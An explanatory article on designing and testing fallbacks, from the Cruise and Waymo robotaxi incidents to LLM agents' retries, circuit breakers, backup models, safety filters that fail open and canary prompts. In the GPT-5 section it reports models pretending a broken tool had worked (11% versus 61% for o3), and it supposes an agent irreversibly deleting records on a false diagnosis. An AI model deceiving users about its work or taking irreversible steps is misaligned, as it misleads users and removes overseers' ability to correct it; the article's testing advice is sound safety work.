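*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane-keeping systems, in which a driver stays available to take over. The original version took effect in January 2021 and allowed these systems on highways at up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*). Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and the minimal risk manoeuvre (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The driver is still part of the fallback, and when the system asks the driver to take over, it must suspend any on-board display the driver is using for something else (UNECE, *UN Regulation No. 157*).

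UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a newer UN regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management systems, credible test environments and evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and that they must keep monitoring its performance on the road. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

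A related draft regulation requires a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A tester can judge a fallback by the same standard, asking whether such a driver would have stopped where the vehicle did, or moved off again.

### Taking sensors away

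The simplest test switches off one signal at a time and checks which mode the car enters. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the complete rule for an autonomous racing car with five signals:

- satellite positioning
- positioning by lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses
- an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation
- wheel speed
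- a separate velocity sensor

The car makes an emergency stop if it loses the inertial sensor, the wheel speeds or both sources of position. If it loses only the velocity sensor, it enters a degraded mode.

Five signals, each present or missing, give 2^5 = 32 combinations, so a tester can try them all. Three lead to normal driving, 3 to the degraded mode and 26 to an emergency stop. In 6 of those 26, missing wheel speeds are the only reason to stop, and the formula as written also assigns normal or degraded mode, so a tester should check that the software gives the stop priority. A car without satellite positioning stays in normal mode as long as its lidar can locate it, but losing the lidar too would then force an emergency stop. Because the rule checks for missing or late signals, it would probably accept a position that arrives on time but is ten metres wrong.

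Researchers usually study wrong or incomplete data by altering recordings of real drives, so they can replay the same street with and without the fault. They black out cameras, delete lidar points, add simulated fog or snow, or delay or slightly rotate one sensor's data. A rotation of 5 degrees moves an object 30 metres away about 2.6 metres sideways, which can put it in the wrong lane. Sensors can also fail together, so *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) used 13 combinations that corrupt the cameras, the lidar or both.

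In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested three systems that use cameras and lidar to detect objects around a car. They also built a version of each with a visual fallback, a route through the software that uses only the cameras. The table shows the mean average precision of one system, BEVFusion-MIT. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

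| Condition | Standard system | With the visual fallback |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| Lidar with a narrow field of view | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| No lidar | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| Simulated snow, level 1 of 5 | 59.4 | 61.0 |
| Simulated snow, level 3 of 5 | 28.1 | 31.8 |
| Simulated snow, level 5 of 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

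Without lidar, the standard system scored zero even though its cameras still worked, while a detector that Zhang and colleagues trained to use only cameras scored 32.6. They attribute the standard system's failure partly to its relying too heavily on lidar, and partly to corrupted lidar data spoiling the combined sensor data. The visual fallback scored about as well as the camera-only detector, retaining 48% of the score achieved with lidar working.

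The fallback works best for faults included in the system's training. A quarter of its training examples had no lidar, and when the researchers trained it without those examples, it scored only 5.2 without lidar. Removing sensors during training wasn't enough by itself. The standard system trained that way scored 12.1 without lidar, and its score with all sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1. In the heaviest snow, which degrades the camera images and adds false lidar points, neither version had a reliable sensor to fall back on.

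The visual fallback doesn't reliably show when the lidar has failed. The system gives the lidar-guided route an average weight of 0.81 when everything works and still about 0.49 when there is no lidar. Zhang and colleagues note that this weight isn't a calibrated measure of the lidar's reliability. A separate check therefore has to detect the loss and make the car slow down or pull over.

Other systems lose less without lidar. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its system retains 67.3% of its detection score without lidar and 85.2% without cameras, and concludes that the system preserves essential safety margins. A detection score can't show that, because it gives a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement the same weight as one in front of the car.

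*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) disturbed the camera and lidar data at several levels of severity and recorded whether the vehicle completed its run and how far it strayed from its path. Several of the camera disturbances produced the brittle pattern, in which the vehicle completed the run at one level and failed at every harsher one.

Tests of lost power or communications need a moving vehicle or a realistic simulator. The tester can cut power to the main computer and check whether the backup can still steer and brake. The tester can also cut the link to remote staff, or delay their replies by 30 seconds and then by ten minutes, repeating each test with the car at a kerb, in a traffic lane and in a junction. The tester should record whether the car avoided a crash, where it waited and what it blocked.

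### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds in a report included in Cruise's filing. The car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). To avoid her, it would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds earlier, when she had only just landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

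The software should then have chosen an emergency stop as its fallback, because the pedestrian was in front of the car. But just before the impact, the lidar sensors used to detect collisions picked up only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car. Its fallback for a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had mislabelled the edge, so the software looked for another place to stop. After pausing for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, with the pedestrian underneath.

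The car ended the manoeuvre because of a much simpler signal, a mismatch between how far one rear wheel and the others had turned. This put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, which triggered an immediate stop. The traction control had reacted to the pedestrian two seconds earlier, so a rule to stop at the first sign of resistance after a collision might have shortened the dragging.

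Exponent found no sensor, computer or software fault that could have contributed, and one camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, so switching off sensors one by one would not have exposed the problem. The car seems to have moved again only because both the impact location and the map were wrong. If it had recognised a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop, and with a correct map it would already have been in an acceptable place to stop. A tester who introduced only one error at a time might have passed the car. A better test would simulate a person under the car and try all four combinations of a right or wrong impact location and a right or wrong map.

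Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but not when somebody may be under the car. After hitting a person, the car should stay still until it has strong evidence that its path is clear. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have continued without investigating.

Cruise updated the software and recalled it in November 2023. The recall notice from NHTSA (2023), the US road safety agency, covers 950 units and describes the defect as a collision detection system that may wrongly make a vehicle pull over after a crash. In its public reply, Cruise reported that it had paused all driving nationwide, created a chief safety officer post and parted with nine people, including key leaders. Its chief executive had also left.

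Some of these changes were a response to how Cruise had informed the authorities. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Staff planned to let a video "speak for itself", but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead officials, but blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement. Cruise accepted its conclusions.

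### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

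Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator more detail. Some traffic lights were out from about noon, and the cars coped for the first few hours. Around 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above the usual level, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. That count includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers as well as those at dark traffic lights.

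The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, which sounds reassuring, but a car that blocks a junction for half an hour and then drives away counts as a success. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a city agency's summary of a hearing in March 2026, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or how many remote staff it has for each car. (SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that must be the number of stops, as only 829 cars were in the area.)

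For a single car, waiting for confirmation is cautious and usually causes little delay. It became harmful because hundreds of cars met the same problem on the same evening and depended on the same staff. Smith notes that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean freeing certain cars first. A tester can't find these problems with one car. In a simulated city, the tester could turn off the traffic lights facing 1, 10, 100 and then 800 cars, and measure how many junctions the cars block and how long an ambulance takes to get through.

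Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the regulator's rules needed to address. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company took full responsibility for "communication gaps" at the hearing. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that have lost power. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there don't need to contact remote staff at each junction.

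This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes a check that Waymo added out of caution. Even if all 7,000 crossings during the power cut were safe, the rule of three would only limit the rate of unsafe crossings to below about 1 in 2,300, so another 7,000 could still include three unsafe ones. The evidence for crossing without help is weaker still, because remote staff had confirmed some of the 7,000. The new message also has to reach the cars. Smith notes that a power cut might take down wireless networks too, and the cars would then get neither the message nor an answer from staff. Waymo should therefore test its fix both with the wireless link working and with it cut.

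### Which lessons apply to software agents

The main lesson from the Cruise crash is that any system that chooses its fallback by working out what went wrong can do harm when it gets the diagnosis wrong. For example, an agent moving customer records to a new database might wrongly conclude that the copy failed, and its clean-up routine might then delete the new records after another program has already deleted the old ones. A tester can check for this by giving the fallback a false diagnosis and confirming that it does nothing irreversible. A simple safeguard outside the model, like the wheel-speed check, could block the deletion of any record that has no other copy.

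The Waymo lesson also applies to AI agents, because many of them can depend on the same model or payment service. If that service fails, they may all pause or ask for help within a minute. An agent that pauses while it has a shared file locked also blocks every other program that needs the file, as a stopped car blocks a junction. A tester should run many copies of the agent against the same outage, even if one copy handles it well.

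An operator can also define an ODD for an AI agent. The shoe shop's agent already switches modes when a tool fails, and the shop could limit the languages and order values the agent handles.

Other parts of the vehicle approach depend on being able to stop. A stopped car can no longer run anyone over, and people nearby can see that it has stopped. An agent that stops may leave its work half-finished, and nobody may notice for days. But an agent has no braking distance, while the Cruise car needed about 6.5 metres to stop from 18 mph. An agent can also often restore data from a backup, whereas nobody can undo an injury. An agent's equivalent of pulling over is to finish or reverse its current step, release anything it has locked and alert a person, all without relying on the model.

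## Designing and testing the fallback itself

The robotaxis that blocked San Francisco's junctions were following their fallback. Fallbacks in other software can also go wrong, because they often go unused until they are needed. Most systems that call a language model over a network have several fallbacks, which take over in a fixed order.

### The usual order of steps

Suppose the shoe shop gives its agent a smaller backup model. The table shows a typical chain, with invented settings.

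| Step | Trigger | Cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timeout** | No reply within 8 seconds | Abandons some answers that were about to arrive, and the shop may still pay for them | One program gives up after 10 seconds while the program below it keeps trying for 30 |
| **Limited retries** | A timeout or a temporary error | A longer wait, and more load on a struggling service | Several layers of software retry without knowing about each other |
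| **Circuit breaker** | 10 of the last 20 calls failed | Blocks some calls that would have worked | It counts only error messages, so a service that returns nonsense never trips it |
| **Backup model or provider** | The breaker blocks the main model | Weaker answers, and a second system to test | The backup relies on the same data centre, login service or quota |
| **Reduced function** | A tool is down, or the backup isn't safe enough for a task | Customers can't do some things | The agent keeps offering what the software no longer allows |
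| **Handover to a person** | No model answers | Staff time and a queue | More requests arrive than staff can handle |
| **Stop** | Staff can't keep up, or someone gives the order | No service | Work stays half-finished and nobody tells the customers |

A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a failing service, so requests go straight to the next step instead of each waiting for a timeout. An open breaker blocks all calls, as in an electrical circuit, whereas a check that "fails open" lets everything through. After a pause, the breaker allows a few trial calls to test whether the service has recovered.

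The shop promises most replies within 30 seconds, and all the steps share that deadline. Two attempts at the main model, with a 1-second wait between them, take up to 17 seconds. One attempt at the backup brings the total to 25, which leaves 5 seconds to show a fixed notice. A third attempt at the main model would leave too little time for the backup. Once the breaker is open, customers wait at most 8 seconds for the backup.

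This order favours usefulness because it keeps answers coming for as long as possible. A safer version reduces the agent's powers when the weaker model takes over. The shop could lower the refund limit to €50 at that point, as it does when it shortens the agent's reasoning.

A shortage of money can also trigger the fallback chain. Microsoft describes TokenOps, a system that adds up what an agent spends over a whole task and can step in before each model call. At about 80% of the budget, it switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with the information it already has. At the limit, a circuit breaker blocks every later call until an operator resumes the task. TokenOps tries the cheaper model first because halting a legitimate task would itself be an outage.

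In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a task from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the number of tasks that finished within the spending cap from 18 to 26. The baseline had no spending control, so a simple cap might have achieved some of this improvement. Microsoft acknowledges that the system can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so an agent that has to answer from incomplete information may just guess at lower cost.

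### How one request becomes 27

Suppose the shop's website, the agent's framework and the library that calls the model each make up to three attempts. When the model is down, the library calls it three times and reports a failure. The framework runs the library twice more, for a total of 3 × 3 = 9 calls. The website then repeats all of that twice more, so one customer's question produces 9 × 3 = 27 calls, although no layer has exceeded its own limit. At the shop's peak of 600 requests an hour, that would be 16,200 calls an hour.

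If each call fails independently with probability p, the average number of calls per request is

calls = (1 − p^27) ÷ (1 − p)

For a single layer with three attempts, the exponent is 3 instead of 27.

| Share of calls that fail | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calls per request, one layer retrying** | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| **Calls per request, three layers retrying** | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 27 |

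The extra load is therefore greatest when the service can least handle it, and in an overload the extra calls cause more failures. If failures were independent and 90% of calls failed, at least one of the three layers' 27 attempts would succeed for 94% of requests, compared with 27% for three attempts. Even then, most customers would have left before the 27th attempt.

Retries work better when only one layer makes them and the others pass the error on. That layer should wait longer after each failure, with some random variation so that thousands of clients don't all retry at once. It should retry only errors that may clear up by themselves, such as a timeout. A cap on retries across the whole system, for instance at 10% of all calls, limits the extra load even in a total outage. Requests that change something also need a safeguard against making the same change twice.

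To find hidden retries, the tester replaces the model with a stub that always returns an error, sends one request and counts the calls that reach the stub. If more than three arrive, another layer is also retrying.

Failures can add load even in a system with automatic protection, as an incident at OpenAI shows. OpenAI (2026) reports that a database copy in one region became unavailable on 19 July during maintenance by its cloud provider. The remaining copies couldn't handle the full workload. Failed requests made the stored results less useful, which increased the load on other services. The automatic failover moved too little traffic elsewhere, and protective controls began rejecting requests. Engineers started moving traffic by hand 38 minutes after the trouble began, and service was back to normal 19 minutes later. OpenAI plans to check explicitly that its services can withstand the loss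 of a database copy, which a drill could have tested in advance.

### Why the backup needs its own safety tests

Suppose the main model wrongly complies with 0.5% of risky requests and the backup with 4%, and the backup handles 5% of traffic. The average failure rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.475% + 0.2% = 0.675%

An operator who sees only the average would underestimate the backup's effect. A 5% share can mean the backup answers everyone for 36 hours in a 30-day month. During those hours, the failure rate is 4% for all customers, eight times the usual rate. The shoe shop requires its agent to refuse at least 99% of forbidden requests. The average of 99.3% meets that requirement, but the backup's 96% doesn't, so the shop shouldn't let this backup issue refunds at all.

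The average is also accurate only if the backup's share of risky requests matches its share of all traffic. If the backup handles 5% of all traffic but 15% of the risky requests, perhaps because it takes over late in long conversations, the average rises to just over 1%.

Ordinary monitoring can also miss the problem. A random sample of 500 risky requests from all traffic would include about 25 that the backup answered. If the backup fails on 4% of risky requests, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of its failures. The operator should therefore sample each model's traffic separately. Before launch, the operator should also send both models the same set of harmful and harmless requests, as in the earlier 500-request test.

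A backup model also has to continue conversations that another model started. It receives instructions that the developers tuned for the main model, and it may need tool requests in a different format. If its context window is smaller, the software may cut the oldest text, which often includes the rules. A tester should run some of the safety tests in new conversations and others in conversations that the backup takes over after 20 turns with the main model. A compressed version of the main model needs the same tests, since compression alone can make a model answer requests it used to refuse.

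### A documented case: GPT-5's mini models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the fallback ChatGPT used in August 2025. When users reached their usage limit, a mini version of each GPT-5 model handled their remaining questions. The card gives results for the larger reasoning model and its mini version on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, answered without web access.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
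|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini (the previous small model) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The remaining questions are presumably those a model declined to answer. The mini model kept only 40% of the larger one's accuracy, but it gave fewer wrong answers because it declined about half the questions. The older o4-mini got about as many right as the newer mini model, but nearly three times as many wrong. The newer model therefore degrades much more gracefully as a fallback, because users can see which questions it didn't answer. But when it did answer, it was right only 46% of the time, compared with 58% for the larger model.

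The mini model did slightly better on safety. It avoided unsafe answers on 93.6% of difficult prompts written by biosafety experts, compared with 92.1% for the larger model. On a selection of adversarial prompts from real use, the rates were 96.8% and 95.7%. Safety held up even though usefulness fell, at least for this one danger. Part of the reason may be that a model with less knowledge of biology can reveal less harmful information.

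It is harder to judge how often the fallback model deceives users. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when it couldn't complete a task, and tested it with web tools that were switched off or returned errors. It deceived the user in 11% of those cases, compared with 61% for the earlier o3. The card's deception results don't include the mini model, and its appendix adds only tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks and images for the mini versions. Customers who reached the limit and were switched to the mini model therefore had no published figure for how often it would pretend that a broken tool had worked.

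Providers' public statements also omit details that operators need. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In October 2026, OpenAI's status page carried a note that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. An operator can't learn from such figures how often its own model was down, or whether a smaller one answered instead. An operator should log which model produced each reply, if the provider returns that information, and review the backup whenever the provider changes it.

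### When a safety filter times out

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 requests an hour, and 10 of the answers would be harmful without a filter. The filter catches nine of them when it works. The table compares what happens each hour if the filter fails open or closed.

| Filter | Harmful answers delivered, failing open | Harmful answers delivered, failing closed | Answers blocked because the filter didn't respond, failing closed |
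|---|---|---|---|
| **Working** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Times out on 1% of answers** | 1.1 | 1 | 100 |
| **Completely down** | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |

When 1% of checks time out, failing open seems harmless because it adds only one harmful answer every ten or eleven hours. In a full outage, it multiplies the number of harmful answers that get through by ten. An operator who chose to fail open based on ordinary days would get the worst result on the day the filter broke. The 1% may also not be a random sample, since long answers take longer to check. If nearly all the timeouts occur on long answers, the filter could be checking almost no long answers.

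Failing closed throughout a full outage blocks about a thousand harmless answers for each harmful one. The operator can block fewer harmless answers by sorting requests. If a simple rule can recognise 95% of requests as harmless, such as questions about opening hours, the system can keep answering those and block only the other 5%. That would block 500 answers an hour instead of 10,000. The operator has to test this rule separately and make sure it doesn't depend on the service that failed.

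Filters are rarely guaranteed to answer every time. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives a reliability of more than 99.9% for two checks on conversations about biology. If that figure is how often a check runs successfully, up to 1 in 1,000 checks could still fail, or up to 10 an hour for the chatbot. The tester should make the filter time out on 1%, 10% and 100% of calls, and count the unchecked answers that reach users and the harmless answers that users never receive.

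A strict filter also takes time when nothing is wrong. If each check takes 0.3 seconds, an agent that makes 30 model calls spends 9 seconds on checks. For a chatbot, the larger delay comes from holding back the answer until the filter has read it. At 60 tokens per second, an answer of 540 tokens takes 9 seconds to write, so a customer who would have seen the first word after 1 second sees nothing for more than 10. Checking the answer in pieces of 60 tokens shortens the wait to a little over 2 seconds, but the customer may then read the beginning of an answer that the filter later blocks.

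### When a spending check times out

Spending checks usually allow more flexibility, because a small overspend does limited damage. The strict version in TokenOps reads the amount spent from a shared store before every model call, and blocks the call if the read fails. Microsoft says this adds one network round trip per call. If a round trip takes 5 milliseconds, 30 calls take 0.15 seconds longer, which is negligible next to model calls that take seconds each. If the store is on another continent and a round trip takes 150 milliseconds, the same 30 calls take 4.5 seconds longer.

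By default, TokenOps reads a local copy instead and corrects the shared total after each call. This avoids the delay, but the copy can be out of date. With ten calls running at once, each costing up to 10 cents, a task could exceed its budget by about a dollar. In an early version, two agents working on the same task each kept their own count, so together they could spend $4 under a $2 cap. Every test passed because each agent stayed under the cap by its own count. Circuit breakers can have the same fault if each of 50 servers has to count ten failures of its own before it stops calling a dead service.

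If the shared store goes down, a sensible compromise is to give each running task a small allowance, say 20 cents, and block further calls once the task has spent it. With 500 tasks running, the operator could lose at most $100, and short tasks would still finish.

A check that fails closed can also give users the wrong explanation. On the evening of 2 June 2026, a configuration change overloaded part of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the service that limits how many requests each customer can send became unhealthy. OpenAI (2026) reports that the system then rejected valid requests to its coding agent, Codex, as if the customers had exceeded their limits. Engineers stopped the false rejections after about 50 minutes with a temporary change. The customers got an explicit error, but it was the one for sending too many requests, when the fault was on OpenAI's side. Software that acts on such an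 error may wait for its quota to reset even though it hasn't used the quota up. A failed check should have its own error message, separate from the one for an exceeded limit.

### How often the main service fails

Operators need fallback plans often. Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of user reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot in the US rose from 6 days in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the fourth and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) lists rapid growth, failures at cloud providers and more complex agent work among the causes.

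The count partly reflects growth in the number of users. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. It had received almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period and made it easier for later days to exceed ten times that median. ChatGPT had only two such days in early 2026, but it had four of the five largest spikes in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. The figures are a sign that disruptions became more common, but they can't be used to rank the services by reliability.

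Availability figures are a better basis for planning. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 99.05% for the Claude API (the interface other companies' software uses) over the 90 days to late April 2026. That amounts to roughly 20 hours of disruption. Notebookcheck cites OpenAI's status page for ChatGPT's figure of 99.64%.

### Backups that fail together

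If two services with those availabilities failed independently, both would be down at the same time 0.95% × 0.36% = 0.0034% of the time, or about 4 minutes in 90 days. On the morning of 3 September 2026, their incidents overlapped for more than half an hour.

A routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex from about 14:43 to 15:17 UTC, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, shows that requests to several Claude models failed at a raised rate from 13:26 to 16:16. Some services for Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, were down for about three and a half hours around the same time. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to fail at once.

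These were partial failures, so many requests still got through. OpenAI's routing error affected its own apps, and companies using its models through the API may have noticed nothing. But the failures at Anthropic and SpaceXAI did affect their APIs, so a system with Claude as its main model and Grok as its backup could have lost both.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", while Anthropic reported only an infrastructure problem. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for one of SpaceX's data centres. A link between the two companies' failures is therefore plausible, but OpenAI's routing error may have been a coincidence.

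An older model from the same provider may not help either. Notebookcheck reports that Anthropic listed Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 as affected by the main incident, along with several Mythos and Fable models. Sonnet 5 wasn't on that list, but it had failed by itself for 19 minutes earlier the same day. An operator who had chosen Opus 4.6 as the backup for Opus 5 would have had trouble with both, while Sonnet 5 might have worked.

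Separate providers can also depend on the same cloud company. Users of AI services quickly noticed failures at Amazon's cloud in October 2025 and at Microsoft's nine days later, according to Ookla's analysis. To find shared dependencies, an operator can list what each step in the chain needs, including logins, network connections, settings and payment accounts, and then block each item in a test. If blocking one item disables both the main model and the backup, the two aren't independent. On 2 June, for example, some ChatGPT users couldn't log in, and switching them to another model wouldn't have helped.

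The backup also needs enough capacity. When a large provider fails, its other customers may move to the same alternatives, so an operator who needs a backup urgently may have to reserve capacity. AWS warns that agents sharing a quota can slow each other down. A background job could also use up the backup's quota before the operator's customers reach it. A small model on the operator's own hardware avoids both problems, but it has to pass the safety tests.

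Status pages are too slow to trigger a fallback. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) puts OpenAI's first notice that day at 14:58, about 15 minutes after the routing error began. The shop's circuit breaker would have tripped after ten failed calls, which takes a minute or two at peak times.

### When quality falls without an outage

A circuit breaker doesn't trip if every request gets a fluent answer, even when the answers are worse. Users reported worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late August. According to its status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes and started to fix them by 12 September, and closed the incident on 17 September.

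In spring 2026, users were again the first to notice a decline. Anthropic traced it to three changes: the lower default effort, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and a system prompt change meant to make answers shorter. These affected its coding agent Claude Code and two related products until 20 April, but not the API, so testing Claude only through the API would not have revealed the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

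OpenAI's status page listed an incident on 27 October 2026 that may have called for a fallback (*6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, 2026). The first notice covered three parts of the API but didn't specify whether the model's answers were slower, missing or worse. An operator can't choose the right fallback without knowing which. If answers are slow, a smaller model may help, but if they are subtly wrong, the operator may need to stop the agent from acting on them.

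### Canary prompts

Canary prompts are fixed test questions that the operator sends regularly to the live system. They can show that answers have changed before user complaints reveal it. A useful set includes ordinary tasks with known answers, forbidden requests, harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, and tasks that need a tool. The shop already sends 20 forbidden refund requests an hour, so it would only have to add the other kinds.

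The canary prompts should take the same route as a customer's request, through the same app, instructions and filters. The operator should send them at different times of day, because a large provider may run one model on several types of hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) mentions three hardware platforms for Claude. Each prompt should also include a detail that changes, such as an order number, so that the answer must be new each time. Otherwise, if the software reuses stored replies, a canary can keep passing with last week's answer.

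A daily set of 100 prompts can still miss small problems. If a fault spoils 1% of answers, the set will miss it on 37% of days (0.99^100), and on other days the fault may look like ordinary variation between runs. The operator can measure that variation by running the set daily for two weeks while the system is working normally, then look for changes that persist over several days. The operator should also add user complaints to the same record, since people ask about things that no fixed set covers.

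The backup needs canary prompts too, even when it handles no customer requests. Otherwise its credential could expire, or the provider could withdraw the model, without anyone noticing.

### Drills

A drill switches off the main model and tests whether the whole fallback chain works, including the people in it. The operator can start with a copy of the system, then use 1% of live traffic, and finally all traffic at a quiet hour. The agent's ability to take irreversible actions should stay off until the earlier drills have gone well.

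For the shop, a drill could go like this:

1. Make every call to the main model time out, without telling the staff on duty exactly when.
2. Record how long the breaker takes to open, how many calls each request produces, and how many customers get an answer within 30 seconds.
3. Send the forbidden refund requests to the backup, and check that the payment software enforces the lower limit.
4. Switch off the backup as well, and count how many requests reach staff with the right order attached.
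5. Restore the services one at a time, and check that no customer got two refunds or none.

Later drills should combine failures, such as removing the safety filter while the backup is running. They should also include a main model that still responds but gives bad answers, to test whether anyone notices. A drill that finds nothing wrong is evidence only about the conditions it covered. If the shop runs the drill at 3 am with 20 customers an hour, it still doesn't know whether the backup can handle 600 an hour.

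### A safe return to normal

A service can fail again while it recovers. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance error at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers cut off traffic in one region. OpenAI (2026) reports that its services had begun to recover by 11:16 am Pacific time, but the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then activated in other regions and dropped traffic there. The services did not fully recover until 2:26 pm. OpenAI now plans to rehearse the recovery as well as the failure.

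Two days later, a faulty configuration disrupted several OpenAI services, and engineers restored the previous version within an hour. They also meant to block the faulty version, but a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working (OpenAI, 2026). About an hour and a half after the repair, an automatic process reinstalled the faulty version and caused a second disruption. Before leaving a degraded mode, an operator should confirm that the cause is gone and that no automatic process can bring it back.

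As with the solar telescope, one successful trial call doesn't show that the main model has recovered. If it still fails on half of all calls, one trial call succeeds half the time, but five in a row succeed only 3% of the time. If it fails on 10% of calls, five in a row succeed 59% of the time. The operator should therefore increase traffic in steps, such as 5%, 25% and 100%, and go back a step if errors rise.

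Successful calls alone don't show that the answers are good or safe. The canary prompts should pass before traffic increases, and the safety filter should be running before the model it checks starts. The shop would bring back the agent's answers first and its refunds last.

After three hours in handover mode at peak times, the shop has a backlog of 1,260 requests, about twice its busiest hour's traffic. Passing them all to the agent at once could overload it and trip the breaker again. The software should first remove the requests that staff have already answered, then release the rest gradually.
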